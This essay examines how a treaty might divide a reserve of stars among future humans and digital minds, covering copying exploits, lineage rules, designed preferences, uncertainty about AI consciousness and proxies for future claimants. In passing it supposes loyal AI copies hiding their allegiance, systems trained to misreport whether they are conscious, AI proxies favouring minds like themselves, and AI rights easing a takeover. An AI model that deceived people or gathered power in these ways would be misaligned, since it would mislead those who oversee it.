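*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal article about which AI to hold responsible when something goes wrong, offers a way to look for loyalty between AIs. Its example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied whenever either of them gets what she wants, and Betty steals some money, Anna will happily take the punishment while Betty keeps it, so the law has to treat them as one.

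This approach would count a trillion copies as one claimant if they all wanted to enlarge the original's estate, and as a trillion claimants if they wanted lives of their own. Giving the loyal copies different favourite colours would not change the count. But the approach would also count a monastery or a very close family as one person, because its members share everything. Copies would have an obvious reason to hide their loyalty to the original until they had received their stars.

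Arbel and colleagues propose letting AI systems sort themselves by their goals, so that no one else has to inspect those goals. Humans would own a new kind of corporation, which AI systems would run and which would have its own property. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, since the corporation could lose its assets if they made a mistake. In time, each corporation would come to behave like a single agent. This is a sensible way to decide whom to sue but a bad way to allocate free galaxies, because each new corporation would add a claim on the tranche, and makers would register as many as the law allowed.

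Planners could also give each lineage a fixed amount, regardless of how many minds it contains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where someone who duplicated herself might have to share her one vote with the duplicates. If the treaty applied this to stars, the woman's lineage would get ten million whether she made a trillion copies or none, so she would gain nothing by copying herself. With a trillion copies, each would get a hundred-thousandth of a star, enough to run a mind on the power a human brain uses for about 10³⁰ years.

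If descendants, including copies, must divide their ancestor's share, a family can't increase its total by making copies. This rule prevents that better than any test of similarity does, but it disadvantages people whose ancestors made many copies. Someone whose great-grandmother made a trillion copies would inherit about a trillionth of what her neighbour did, through no choice of her own. The rule also doesn't cover minds without a family. If a company trains an AI system on the writings of billions of people, it isn't clear whose descendant the system is. If the company has to provide for the system, what the system receives depends on the company's share.

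A founder with many copies could get around a lineage rule by paying a childless person to register as the maker of half of them. The copies would then draw on that person's share as well as the founder's. A deeper objection is that if every star in the reserve already belongs to some founder's lineage, the reserve is just the founders' property handed out over time, and a newcomer whose maker has no share to give would get nothing.

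### Cut-off dates, permits and endowments

A treaty could give shares of the reserve only to those who existed before a certain date. If the date had already passed by the time anyone announced the rule, nobody could create claimants to exploit it. But a single past date would exclude everyone the reserve is meant for.

A cutoff date that moved with each tranche would be less harsh. For a tranche due in year 1,000, the planners might count only minds that already existed in year 900. People born in the last century of waiting would miss that tranche and have to hope for the next, which could be 9,000 years away. But makers would get around the cutoff by creating their copies in year 899. They might also argue about whether a saved file counts as an existing mind, since storing a trillion files takes far fewer resources than running a trillion minds.

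The planners could require every claimant to have been running for the whole thousand years, but this would do little to deter mass copying. At 20 watts each, a trillion copies running for a thousand years would use less energy than the Sun gives off in two thousandths of a second, which is tiny compared with the 9.9 × 10¹⁶ stars at stake. The requirement would do more harm to honest claimants, especially the short-lived minds that Shulman and Bostrom worry about. A company could delete these minds before they qualified, leaving the worst-treated minds with no claim.

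Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction by asking what we would do if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think we would soon restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits, because otherwise a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. If we would accept such a limit for humans, applying it to digital minds need not be discriminatory.

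But a limit has to be very tight to protect a reserve that lasts for thousands of years. Suppose the treaty lets every lineage grow by 1% a year. Half of the ten billion founders use the full allowance and the others have no descendants. After a thousand years, the first half's lineages have grown 21,000-fold and take 99.995% of an equal division. Only a limit close to replacement would prevent this, and it would stop people from having families of a size that seems reasonable today.

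If planners refuse a permit, they wrong nobody who would have been born, at least if Feinberg is right that nobody has a right to come into existence. It is harder to decide how to treat minds that were made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman think a society might limit the political power of copies that came from illegal mass-replication, even though they have the same moral status as similar minds with a lawful origin. Limiting their votes seems defensible, because the point of the crime was to gain votes. But a copy needs energy to stay alive, so denying it any resources would kill it for its maker's crime.

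The treaty could make anyone who creates minds in breach of it pay for them. More generally, it could require every creator to endow each new mind, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that would-be parents post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Poor people could then afford fewer children than rich people, which is a drawback in a reserve meant to help those who start with nothing.

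The bond stops a maker from profiting by making copies only if the endowment replaces the new minds' claim on the reserve. If they can also draw on the reserve, loyal copies could give her back the endowment along with their stars, and she would have lost only the use of it for a while. Shares by lineage work in much the same way, except that planners can insist on a minimum for each child. A minimum would rarely stop her, because with ten million stars she could give a trillion copies a hundred-thousandth of a star each.

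Still, a required endowment has the clear advantage of ensuring that someone has provided for a mind before it exists, whereas the other remedies mainly decide who goes without. It makes sense to combine the endowment with a fund for minds whose makers die, go bankrupt or vanish, as long as the makers can't get the money.

### Minds made to want

If the reserve were divided according to need or strength of desire, copying minds would not get their maker a larger share, but designing them might. The maker could create a single mind that would be miserable with anything less than a galaxy.

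How seriously to take a designed mind's desire is partly a technical question. Shulman and Bostrom explain that in standard utility theory, the strength of a preference has meaning only in comparison with the same agent's other preferences. If an engineer doubles every number in a mind's utility function, the mind makes the same choices. Comparing one mind's desire with another's requires an extra rule, such as giving every agent an equal say. That rule would stop makers from inflating desires, but it might also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a human.

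Political philosophers have a different reason to disregard how intense a desire is. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on Rawls, for whom a citizen's claims depend on her needs as a citizen, not on how badly she wants something. In his view, a just state gives people rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life, and lets them choose the plan. If a reserve worked this way, the mind that craved a galaxy would get an ordinary share.

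Giving a claim less weight because somebody engineered it is reasonable for a craving, but less so for a need. If a father altered an embryo so that his daughter would be in agony without an expensive drug, her pain would be as bad as if the mutation had been an accident, and she wouldn't have chosen it. It would be cruel to tell her that her claim is weaker because somebody engineered it. The father's responsibility is a good reason to make *him* pay for the drug. Likewise, if a digital mind's maker has given it enormous needs, the maker should be responsible for meeting them, and the reserve should be used only if the maker can't. Planners could also forbid such designs in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's paper on rapid AI progress, considers basic standards for the kinds of mind that a society allows to exist.

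Some makers of digital minds would want minds that ask for very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences, such a mind is very well off without any share of the reserve. A planner who wanted to keep the reserve small could fill the future with minds like this and report that every claimant was content.

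We should be suspicious of contentment as a measure of what a mind is due, because contentment can be designed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it, and that one unusually compliant individual could be copied into a huge exploited underclass. They also advise against making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been made. A trustee could hold a share for each mind, whether or not it asked for one, and let it claim the share later if its wishes changed. But if a mind really cares about nothing except the existence of fourteen stars, holding a share for it would tie up energy that others could use.

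Someone planning to raid the reserve would want to create minds that were content to give him everything. Goldstein and Salib discuss the electoral version of this problem at the end of *Liberalism Forever*. They suggest that AI systems designed to do a particular person's bidding might have no vote, since their votes would only duplicate that person's. They also suggest requiring some random variation in the political views of new AI systems, or giving all of them basic liberal values. They think many such rules would have to be in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

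Neither idea transfers easily from votes to stars. A loyal servant may have no independent opinion to express in an election, so losing its vote does it little harm, but it still needs energy to live, and losing its share could kill it. Random variation would protect a tranche only if it made almost every copy independent. If 99% of the woman's trillion copies turned out to have minds of their own and kept their shares, the other 1% could still give her nearly a quadrillion stars, about 100 million times what she would have received without copying.

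A better rule might let loyal minds use a share but not give it away. Their maker would no longer receive their shares, but the minds could still spend their time and energy on his projects, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary affection.

The planners themselves may be tempted to use the same techniques. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to protect a small human share would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it. They compare this with how societies already protect expensive minorities, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is wrong to design someone's preferences so that she will agree to your terms. Most people would be horrified by the idea of genetically engineering children to be obedient.

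They see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, but the programmer of a digital mind has to choose some goals for it. And a child engineered to be obedient might have other desires that the engineering suppressed, while a well-designed digital mind might have no such conflict. The second difference offers limited comfort, because a slave-owner would also want slaves who felt no inner conflict. It seems much easier to justify giving new minds a general respect for agreements than a fixed belief that humans should have 0.01% of the universe, because a mind with that respect could still object to a particular agreement.

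### When nobody knows whether they feel anything

The copies discussed so far were assumed to be conscious. In practice, planners may have to divide a tranche without knowing whether a large class of AI systems has moral status.

Suppose ten billion humans and a trillion such systems are waiting for the same 10¹⁷ stars. If the planners treat the systems as equals but the systems feel nothing, 99% of the tranche goes to whoever controls them. Each human gets 99,000 stars instead of ten million, which lowers the value of each human's share by about 5% if, as before, every tenfold increase in energy counts the same. If the planners exclude the systems but the systems do have moral status, a trillion beings get nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise points out that the stakes of failing to recognise consciousness grow with the number of subjects in a single system.

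The planners can guard against the worst of this with a tiny fraction of the tranche. A millionth of a star could run a mind that uses as much power as a human brain for about 10²⁹ years. Giving that much to each of a trillion systems would take a million stars, or one hundred-billionth of the tranche. The planners could set this aside even if they thought it unlikely that the systems felt anything. Full equality would take a much larger share, but they can postpone it until they understand the systems better.

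Giving the systems full shares at once would risk an AI takeover as well as waste. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take over by giving them more legitimate power. A trustee could instead keep control of the stars and pay for the systems' upkeep.

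Digital minds, unlike humans, could be saved and restarted later, so their exclusion would not have to be permanent. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running the systems on this. If people decide in 500 years that a certain kind of system was conscious, they could restart the saved ones and give them their shares, though this would not undo any suffering in the meantime.

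Evidence that a system is conscious would be harder to trust once shares depended on it. AI systems learn from text that humans wrote, so they may talk like conscious beings without being conscious. *When Should We Protect AI?* therefore gives little weight to behaviour alone and asks for several kinds of evidence that agree, including evidence about a system's internal structure. It is easier to count systems by their observable traits. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, defines digital minds by traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral consideration. That definition works for a forecast, but if a treaty used it to allocate shares, makers would know which traits to build.

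The remedies for copying would distort the evidence about which systems are conscious, in opposite directions. Makers would train their systems to insist that they were conscious if each new mind could draw on the reserve, and to deny it if makers had to endow each new mind from their own share. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts, whose median forecast was that 11.5% of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences. The survey did not ask how that figure would change if makers lost part of their share of the universe whenever one of their systems said it was conscious.

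The public may not favour generosity either. The median forecasts in the same survey were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. A right to part of the universe would presumably be even less popular.

Some philosophers would object to this focus on feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that, on Rawls's account, being a person requires a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. They think an AI system could in principle have both without feeling anything, although they doubt that today's systems do. On that view, some of the stars that went to systems without feelings would not have been wasted.

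Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account might also reduce the number of claimants, because the abilities it ties to personhood appear over a whole life. They suggest that a copy that runs for a few minutes could be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. This would disqualify copies that a maker ran only on the day claimants were counted. A trillion lasting copies would still be a trillion persons, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current rules for humans could simply be extended to them.

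### Future people and digital minds in the same queue

A human born in 300 years and a digital mind made in the same year both depend on decisions made before either exists. Being expected first doesn't give either a stronger claim. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and whether they were born or manufactured.

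Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A doctor with one dose of a drug may give it to a younger patient who will benefit more, without thinking the older one matters less. Similarly, the planners could set different rules for humans and digital minds because the two live and reproduce differently.

The strongest practical difference between humans and digital minds is that humans can't wait for a later share. If ageing and accidents still kill people, a human who misses one tranche will be dead long before the next, while a digital mind could be stored using almost no resources and restarted when its share arrived. Being switched off for 9,000 years is still a serious loss for someone with friends or unfinished work. Even so, when a tranche is too small for everyone, humans' inability to wait is a reason to serve them earlier, but not to give them more in total.

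Loyalty to one's own community is a weaker reason to favour humans over digital minds than it may seem. States spend more on their own citizens than on foreigners with greater needs, but Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital minds who work as advisers, administrators or assistants may be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world. In a distant galaxy, a human settler's nearest neighbours might all be digital.

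Separate funds would protect humans from being outnumbered without ranking them above anyone else. If the planners set aside 1% of the 10¹⁷ stars for humans, ten billion people would get 100,000 stars each. That is about what each person had left after the woman made her trillion copies, but further copying could not reduce it. The other 99% would still need a rule against copying, and the human fund would need a similar rule if anybody invented Shulman and Bostrom's baby machine.

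Emulations would be the hardest people to assign to a fund. A woman who moved from her body to a computer would keep her memories and moral status, so removing her from the human fund would be unfair. But if she stayed, each of her copies could ask for the same treatment. The planners could let her keep one place, shared with any copies. That would be fair to the other humans on the fund but hard on a copy who had long ago stopped thinking of herself as the same person.

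## Who would represent them in the meantime?

A treaty can create one fund for later humans and another for digital minds as soon as the parties sign it. Most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet, so someone has to represent them for a thousand years or more by managing both funds, interpreting their rules and keeping others from raiding them.

### Clients who cannot complain

A client can tell her lawyer what she wants and sack him if he ignores it. Voters have less control over a member of parliament, but they choose her at one election and can remove her at the next. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), called these two kinds of control authorisation and accountability. People born 300 years from now can exercise neither, because they can't choose or instruct a representative today, or reward or dismiss one based on the work.

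Pitkin also thought that representing people means responding to them, which is possible only if they can act and judge for themselves. Looking after someone who can't is closer to guardianship. Courts appoint guardians for small children who inherit property, and this often works well, but only because the court supervises the guardian and the child can sue once grown. An unborn beneficiary's guardian would have no court supervising him unless the present parties set one up. In ordinary circumstances, he would also die long before she could object to anything he did.

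Very long lives would remove that last difficulty. If a trustee appointed at the signing is still in office 300 years later, a newcomer can demand to see the accounts, and the trustee knows from the start to expect this.

Planners could also look for proxies who need little supervision. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, describes a "gyroscopic" representative, who acts on her own convictions whether or not voters are watching. But the present parties would choose the proxy, and they have an interest in choosing someone who won't cause them much trouble.

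Even a devoted proxy would have a conflict of interest, because its clients would disagree with each other. Under the AI 2040 schedule, the second tenth of the endowment is released after 100 years. Someone born in year 90 would want that release to go ahead, while someone born in year 900 might prefer to hold everything back until she can claim some of it.

The non-identity problem, that today's choices affect who will exist, makes the representative's job even stranger. She can insist that whoever lives in a galaxy has enough energy, but she has no obvious authority to say whether the galaxy should go to a community that wants children or one that wants wilderness.

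### What a proxy might be able to do

Suppose in year 400 the founders want to open a reserved galaxy 600 years early. A proxy who can only *speak* can publish an objection, but the founders can go ahead anyway. This power is useful when the founders are undecided or care what others think of them.

A proxy with the power to *delay* could make the founders wait, perhaps for 50 years. In an elected parliament, a delay of a few months can defeat a bill, since governments have only a few years to pass their laws. But people who expect to live for a million years can wait 50. A power to delay would therefore be much weaker where planners would need it, unless the founders had a physical reason to hurry, such as a galaxy about to drift out of reach. A *veto* doesn't have this weakness, but it gives the founders a reason to replace the proxy or abolish the office.

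A *trustee* holds the title to the galaxy, so the founders cannot lawfully take it without her consent. This makes hers the strongest form of representation, but also the most dangerous for the beneficiaries. If she is corrupt, she can give away everything they were going to get, while a corrupt spokesman can only waste their chance to be heard. Trust law has safeguards against this, but they depend on courts that last as long as a trustee might be tempted.

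### The offices that countries have tried

Several governments have appointed proxies for future generations, mostly with the environment and public debt in mind. None of these proxies holds property for the unborn. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found almost all such offices have only "soft" powers, such as giving advice and publishing reports.

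| Office | Years | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's parliamentary commissioner | 2001–2006 | See every bill, demand information, take time to prepare an opinion | Parliament abolished it after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2012 | Suspend decisions, go to court | Parliament merged it into a general human rights office |
| Wales's commissioner | 2015 onwards | Review public bodies, which must reply in public | Still in place |
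| Finland's parliamentary committee | 1993 onwards | Study the future and answer the government's reports on it | Still in place |

Israel's office had the most detailed formal powers. According to a paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations about its own work, the parliament's secretariat had to send the commission every bill. The commissioner decided which bills mattered to future generations, and committee chairmen then had to invite him to their debates and allow him reasonable time to collect data. A summary of his opinion went to the whole parliament along with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, although a minister could refuse on grounds such as national security.

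The commissioner's right to a reasonable time let him delay bills. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), the first and only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, recalls that he rarely used this power, and then only behind the scenes, because delaying a bill risked antagonising everyone. Members of parliament abolished the office anyway. They objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it had gone beyond supplying facts to deciding what was morally good and bad, which was the members' job.

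The law had protected the commissioner himself quite well. He served a five-year term, could not have been active in party politics for the two years before it, and could be removed only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction. Parliament abolished the post anyway. A treaty that made a proxy hard to dismiss but let the parties abolish her office would have the same gap.

Hungary's ombudsman was stronger, and Averchenkova and colleagues report that critics found the office too intrusive. Its end is harder to interpret than that of Israel's office, because Hungary's new constitution merged several ombudsmen into one office at the same time. Since 2012, a deputy commissioner in the combined office has represented future generations, with less independence than the ombudsman had.

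The Welsh commissioner can't block a public body's decisions but can review the body and make recommendations, and the body must publish its reasons if it does not follow them. The first commissioner used this formal power only twice. Her best-known success came through argument, when she opposed a £1.4 billion motorway extension near Newport and suggested spending the money on public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car. The first minister cancelled the road in 2019 and publicly credited the Well-being of Future Generations Act, the law that created her post. Her annual budget peaked at £1.8 million, about 0.13% of the road's price.

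Finland gives the job to its parliament's Committee for the Future, which has 17 ordinary members who answer to living voters and seldom handle bills. That makes the committee easy for other politicians to tolerate, but its members have the same reasons to favour the present as the colleagues they advise.

There are too few cases to conclude that powerful offices are abolished and weak ones survive, and weakness offers little protection. The Office of Technology Assessment had no power over legislation. It advised the US Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress closed it in 1995. John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* reports that the office produced 750 studies, that 91% of congressional staff in one survey found its work useful or very useful, and that its studies of synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion.

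People interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues thought support from several parties was the best protection. Wales also held a national conversation before it passed its law, which made the law harder to attack as imposed from above. For a reserve, the equivalent would be support from rival states that disagree about nearly everything else. One of them might protect the proxy just to keep another from getting the stars.

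### An envoy on hold

The closest thing to a worldwide commitment is the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, which world leaders adopted in September 2024. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist "and who will inherit this planet". Read literally, this excludes anyone born around another star. The leaders promised to consider the needs of later generations and to review progress during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. They also "took note" of a proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, which does not commit them to appointing one.

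The envoy has not yet been appointed. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that a senior UN official expected an appointment within weeks of the summit. In June 2025, however, the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. *Paragraph 32(a)*, an entry in the UN's public tracker of the declaration, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms.

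Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of governments that presses for action, and UN officials have planned a network of staff in each agency who would be responsible for future generations. In March 2026, the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations. It will screen major proposals for their effect on young people and develop an index of inequality between generations. But the screening covers people who already exist, and policies that suit them may not suit people born in 2300.

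Governments were willing to sign a declaration about future generations but not to pay for a single official to represent them. Appointing a proxy for the reserve in the treaty, with a budget that needs no annual vote, would at least avoid that funding problem.

### A house of parliament for posterity

The philosophers John and MacAskill want governments to go much further. They attribute political short-sightedness to poor information about the future, weak motivation to care about it, and institutions that punish politicians who do. They propose four reforms because no single one could fix all of these problems.

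Governments could set up independent research institutes to study long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. They could also create *futures assemblies*, permanent bodies of 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lot, who would serve for about two years on a good salary and advise on behalf of future generations. The precedent is Ireland's 2016 citizens' assembly, which led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. But that assembly wasn't asked to represent future generations, so its success is stronger evidence that citizens can deliberate well than that they can speak for people who don't yet exist.

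Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Anyone proposing a law with significant long-term effects would have to describe those effects, and might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A bill in the British House of Lords would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill want no fixed limit and would not discount an effect merely because it is centuries away.

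Their boldest proposal, which they call speculative, is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Both houses would have to pass every law. Citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts, would fill the upper house and pursue measurable long-term goals. Their pensions would depend on how things turned out decades later. In one version, later members would set the pensions of earlier ones, knowing that their own successors would judge them too.

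Delayed pensions are a clever substitute for accountability, and they would work better for a reserve than for a parliament. A trustee who lived long enough could go unpaid until year 1,000, when newcomers would vote on whether she had earned a star as her pension. This would give her a reason to please the newcomers she was supposed to serve, but also a reason to admit ones designed to be grateful, so someone else would have to decide who counted as a claimant.

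The upper house faces several democratic objections. Living people would have to obey its decisions but could not vote it out. Its members would not know what later people wanted, and later people would disagree among themselves, so a member could easily attribute her own politics to them. Both sides of a budget debate, for example, could claim to speak for future people, one by opposing debt and the other by calling for new railways. Averchenkova and colleagues report similar doubts among scholars about giving any proxy a vote. Some critics also fear that people will stop trusting a government that seems to serve someone other than them. These critics would rather improve institutions in general, since well-run countries tend to leave more to later generations.

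Impact statements also have practical problems, as critics point out. Opponents of building projects already use environmental assessments to delay construction on flimsy grounds, and nobody can check a forecast about the year 2500. Having an independent institute write the statements instead of politicians would reduce bias but would not make the forecasts any easier.

John and MacAskill answer part of this by giving the lower house an equal veto and adding a constitution that protects the rights of present and future people. They also accept that the more powerful offices have not survived politically so far, and they would begin with the milder reforms.

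The democratic objection seems weaker when the proxy guards only a reserve. An upper house could block a school budget or pension increase that voters were counting on, but a proxy who refuses to open a distant galaxy takes away nothing that living people already have. Her mandate could be limited to the reserve.

### Playing the part of a later generation

Small-scale trials can test whether a proxy with no formal power changes what people decide. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed that some living people should negotiate as an "imaginary future generation". In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls his shock at hearing that the Iroquois had long made decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come. The Japanese township of Yahaba was the first to use Saijo's idea.

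Economists tried it in the laboratory in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology. They arranged 180 students in 12 chains, each with five "generations" of three people. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two options and agree how to share the money:

- Option A paid the group 900 yen more than option B, but cut both of the next generation's payments by 900 yen.
- Option B left the next generation with the same choice that its predecessors had faced.

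If every generation chose B, each would get 2,700 yen. If every generation chose A, the first would get 3,600, the second 2,700, the third 1,800, and so on. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones. In seven chains, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the generations that followed. The other five chains had no such member.

Groups with a stand-in chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one. The stand-ins seem to have persuaded people, since 54% of the ordinary members of their groups favoured the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of members in groups without one. The effect was greatest in groups with few generous people. With a stand-in, these groups chose the sustainable option about as often as groups made up entirely of generous people.

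These are large differences for such a small intervention, but the 60 decisions were not independent, because each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. A cautious estimate of the sample size is therefore 12, the number of chains. Much of the later work comes from the same circle of researchers, including *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021), which applies a "deliberative approach" to the same dilemma. A replication by an unconnected team would be more persuasive.

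The stand-ins were not entirely reliable either. Of the 33 whose final opinions the researchers could classify, ten favoured option A, which harmed the people they were supposed to represent. The stand-ins had a share in their own group's money, and if the group divided it equally, option A was worth an extra 300 yen to each member, or about three dollars. If three dollars is enough to tempt nearly a third of proxies, planners should worry about how proxies would act with a galaxy at stake.

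The experiment's design also favoured the stand-in. She was one of three people in a small room, and she represented fellow students who were due to walk in a few minutes later. A single proxy would be easier to ignore at a conference of 200 governments, and the people she represented might be a million years away. The experiment supports giving future claimants a representative while the parties are still deciding how much to reserve, but it offers no evidence that a representative would protect the reserve afterwards from people who had already made up their minds.

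### Speaking for minds nobody has built

The students could guess what the next group wanted, because it wanted money just as they did. Proxies for future humans can also guess from what they want themselves. One person whom Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed places an empty chair at events and asks the audience to imagine their great-great-grandchildren in it. It is much harder to know whom to imagine in the chair when the proxy represents a digital mind that runs as a thousand copies and merges them every evening.

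A *human guardian* for future digital minds could assume that they would want things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy, matter and the chance to revise a decision later. That would be enough for her to argue against burning a star's fuel early. But she would not know whether they would rather sleep for 9,000 years or run very slowly in the meantime, or whether they would regard merging two copies as a reunion or a death.

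She would also belong to the group that loses when digital minds share in a tranche. Planners could give her a fixed payment at the first division and bar her from later tranches, but her friends and children would still be eligible for them. Judges step aside from cases that affect their families, but any human who replaced her would be just as involved.

*Existing AI systems* would have less to gain from favouring humans, and they might know things about being copied, paused or edited that no human could. But an AI system trained on human writing may have more in common with us than with a later mind of a completely different design, so not being human wouldn't be enough to make it a good representative of that mind.

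An AI proxy would have its own conflicts of interest. If it has interests, it may want the same energy as its clients, and newer systems might take over the hardware it runs on. It might also unintentionally favor minds like its own when defining which minds deserve a share. If the company that trained it hoped to claim stars through the systems it planned to build, the proxy might use very loose criteria for which systems should count.

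Planners could examine an AI proxy more thoroughly than a human one. They could test it on ten thousand invented disputes before appointing it, and keep a sealed copy to check in 500 years whether its successor's judgement had drifted. Proxies from rival companies could look for mistakes in each other's arguments. Such tests would catch inconsistency and some kinds of favouritism, but they could not show that the proxy was right about what its clients wanted, since the testers would not know that either. It would be reckless to make an AI system the sole trustee of most of the universe because it had tested well, so an AI proxy should probably start by speaking for its clients while someone else holds legal title.

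An *aligned superintelligence*, meaning one that reliably tries to do what its principals want, would presumably know more about possible minds than any other adviser. It might be able to simulate what a future claimant would say, although a sufficiently detailed simulation could itself be a mind with a claim. If every government at the conference brought its own superintelligent adviser to help defend its share, future claimants would still have no adviser. The parties could commission one for them, so that they would not lose merely because they were less ably represented, but the parties would still write its instructions, including the definition of a claimant.

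### Will a superintelligence be good at philosophy?

All of this assumes that a very capable AI system would also reason well about ethics. A reader of the AI 2040 scenario challenged this assumption in an online discussion. The scenario's supplement on space governance acknowledges that torture and slavery are hard to define precisely enough to ban across the universe, and suggests that superintelligent systems could help. Those systems would have to work out, among other things, what makes an experience negative.

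The reader found it strange that the delegates would negotiate a cosmic treaty before asking the AI systems to solve most of moral philosophy, since systems that can solve problems this deep could probably do that with slightly more time. The reader also objected that the scenario did not seem to explain how the systems became competent in philosophy. It seemed to assume that this competence comes with superintelligence, when it might not develop by default.

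One of the scenario's writers accepted much of this. He thought the systems might well be able to solve nearly all the problems, and that letting them do so was basically right. The team had described a particular settlement to be more concrete than "hand over to the AIs". On the second objection, he agreed that making AI systems this good at philosophy could be very difficult and might not happen by default, and he wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The hope in the scenario is that many people will work with roughly human-level AI systems for many years before superintelligence arrives, and make progress in that time.

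The first objection matters a great deal to future claimants, because galaxies are hard to take back once they have owners. A year's delay to ask first would be negligible compared with the time it takes to reach even the nearest large galaxy. The parties might not want to hear the answer, which is another reason for future claimants to have an adviser who asks.

The hope of gradual progress is reasonable but hard to rely on, because philosophical mistakes can go unnoticed. A faulty bridge falls down, and a computer can check a proof line by line. But if an adviser wrongly concludes that a certain kind of mind has no moral status, nobody builds a home for such minds or gives them a share, and none of them can complain, so the records look the same as if the adviser had been right.

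Planners could guard more strongly against wrongly excluding a class of minds than against wrongly including one. Advice to exclude a class could expire after a century unless new, separately trained advisers reached the same conclusion, while advice to include one could take effect at once, at least for basic upkeep. This wouldn't make the advisers wiser, but it would give a better philosopher the chance to overrule them before the resources were used up.

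### What standing AI systems have so far

Lawmakers designed the existing offices for future generations with people in mind. The UN declaration discusses technology only as something for humans to use responsibly and share fairly, and does not address whether AI systems might have interests. Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho denied it by law in 2022, and Utah banned government bodies from recognising it in 2024. A proxy for digital minds could not rely on a client being a legal person in either state, though trustees there can already hold property for specified purposes and for people not yet born.

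AI companies have more freedom to experiment, and Anthropic has made some small concessions in case its models have interests. In August 2025 it let some versions of its Claude model end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to preserve the models it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it has about how the company develops and uses later models. These interviews are probably the nearest thing yet to an AI system speaking for its successors, but Anthropic did not commit to acting on the preferences it records.

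## What would a reserve cost, and could it last?

Keeping a galaxy unused for a thousand years wastes the starlight it emits in that time, and meanwhile the expansion of space carries other galaxies permanently out of reach. These losses are small compared with the risk that somebody takes the reserve before its beneficiaries exist.

### What waiting costs

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how fast galaxies move out of reach. A light signal sent today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years, but the expansion of space carries more distant galaxies away too quickly for the signal ever to reach them. About 20 billion galaxies are within that distance, and roughly three of them, or about one part in five billion, pass beyond it every year.

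Spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies than light could. A fleet that averaged 80% of the speed of light would cover 80% of the distance, and so about half of the volume. But a year's delay would reduce what the fleet could reach by nearly the same proportion as it would for light. Ord also estimates that there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars within reach, far more than Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn did, but this doesn't change the proportion lost either.

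The table also shows how much light a star like the Sun, which shines for about ten billion years, would waste in the meantime. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, a 1% chance each century that somebody seizes the reserve.

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Share of a Sun-like star's light wasted | Chance that nobody has seized the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
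| 100 years | 300 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 30,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 million years | over 3 million | 0.02% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 billion years | about 4 billion | 20% | 10% | practically zero |

If the reserve had a 1% risk of being stolen each century, the expected loss would be half a million times the loss from cosmic expansion. Even if the true risk were a thousand times smaller, the expected loss from theft would still be 500 times the loss from expansion.

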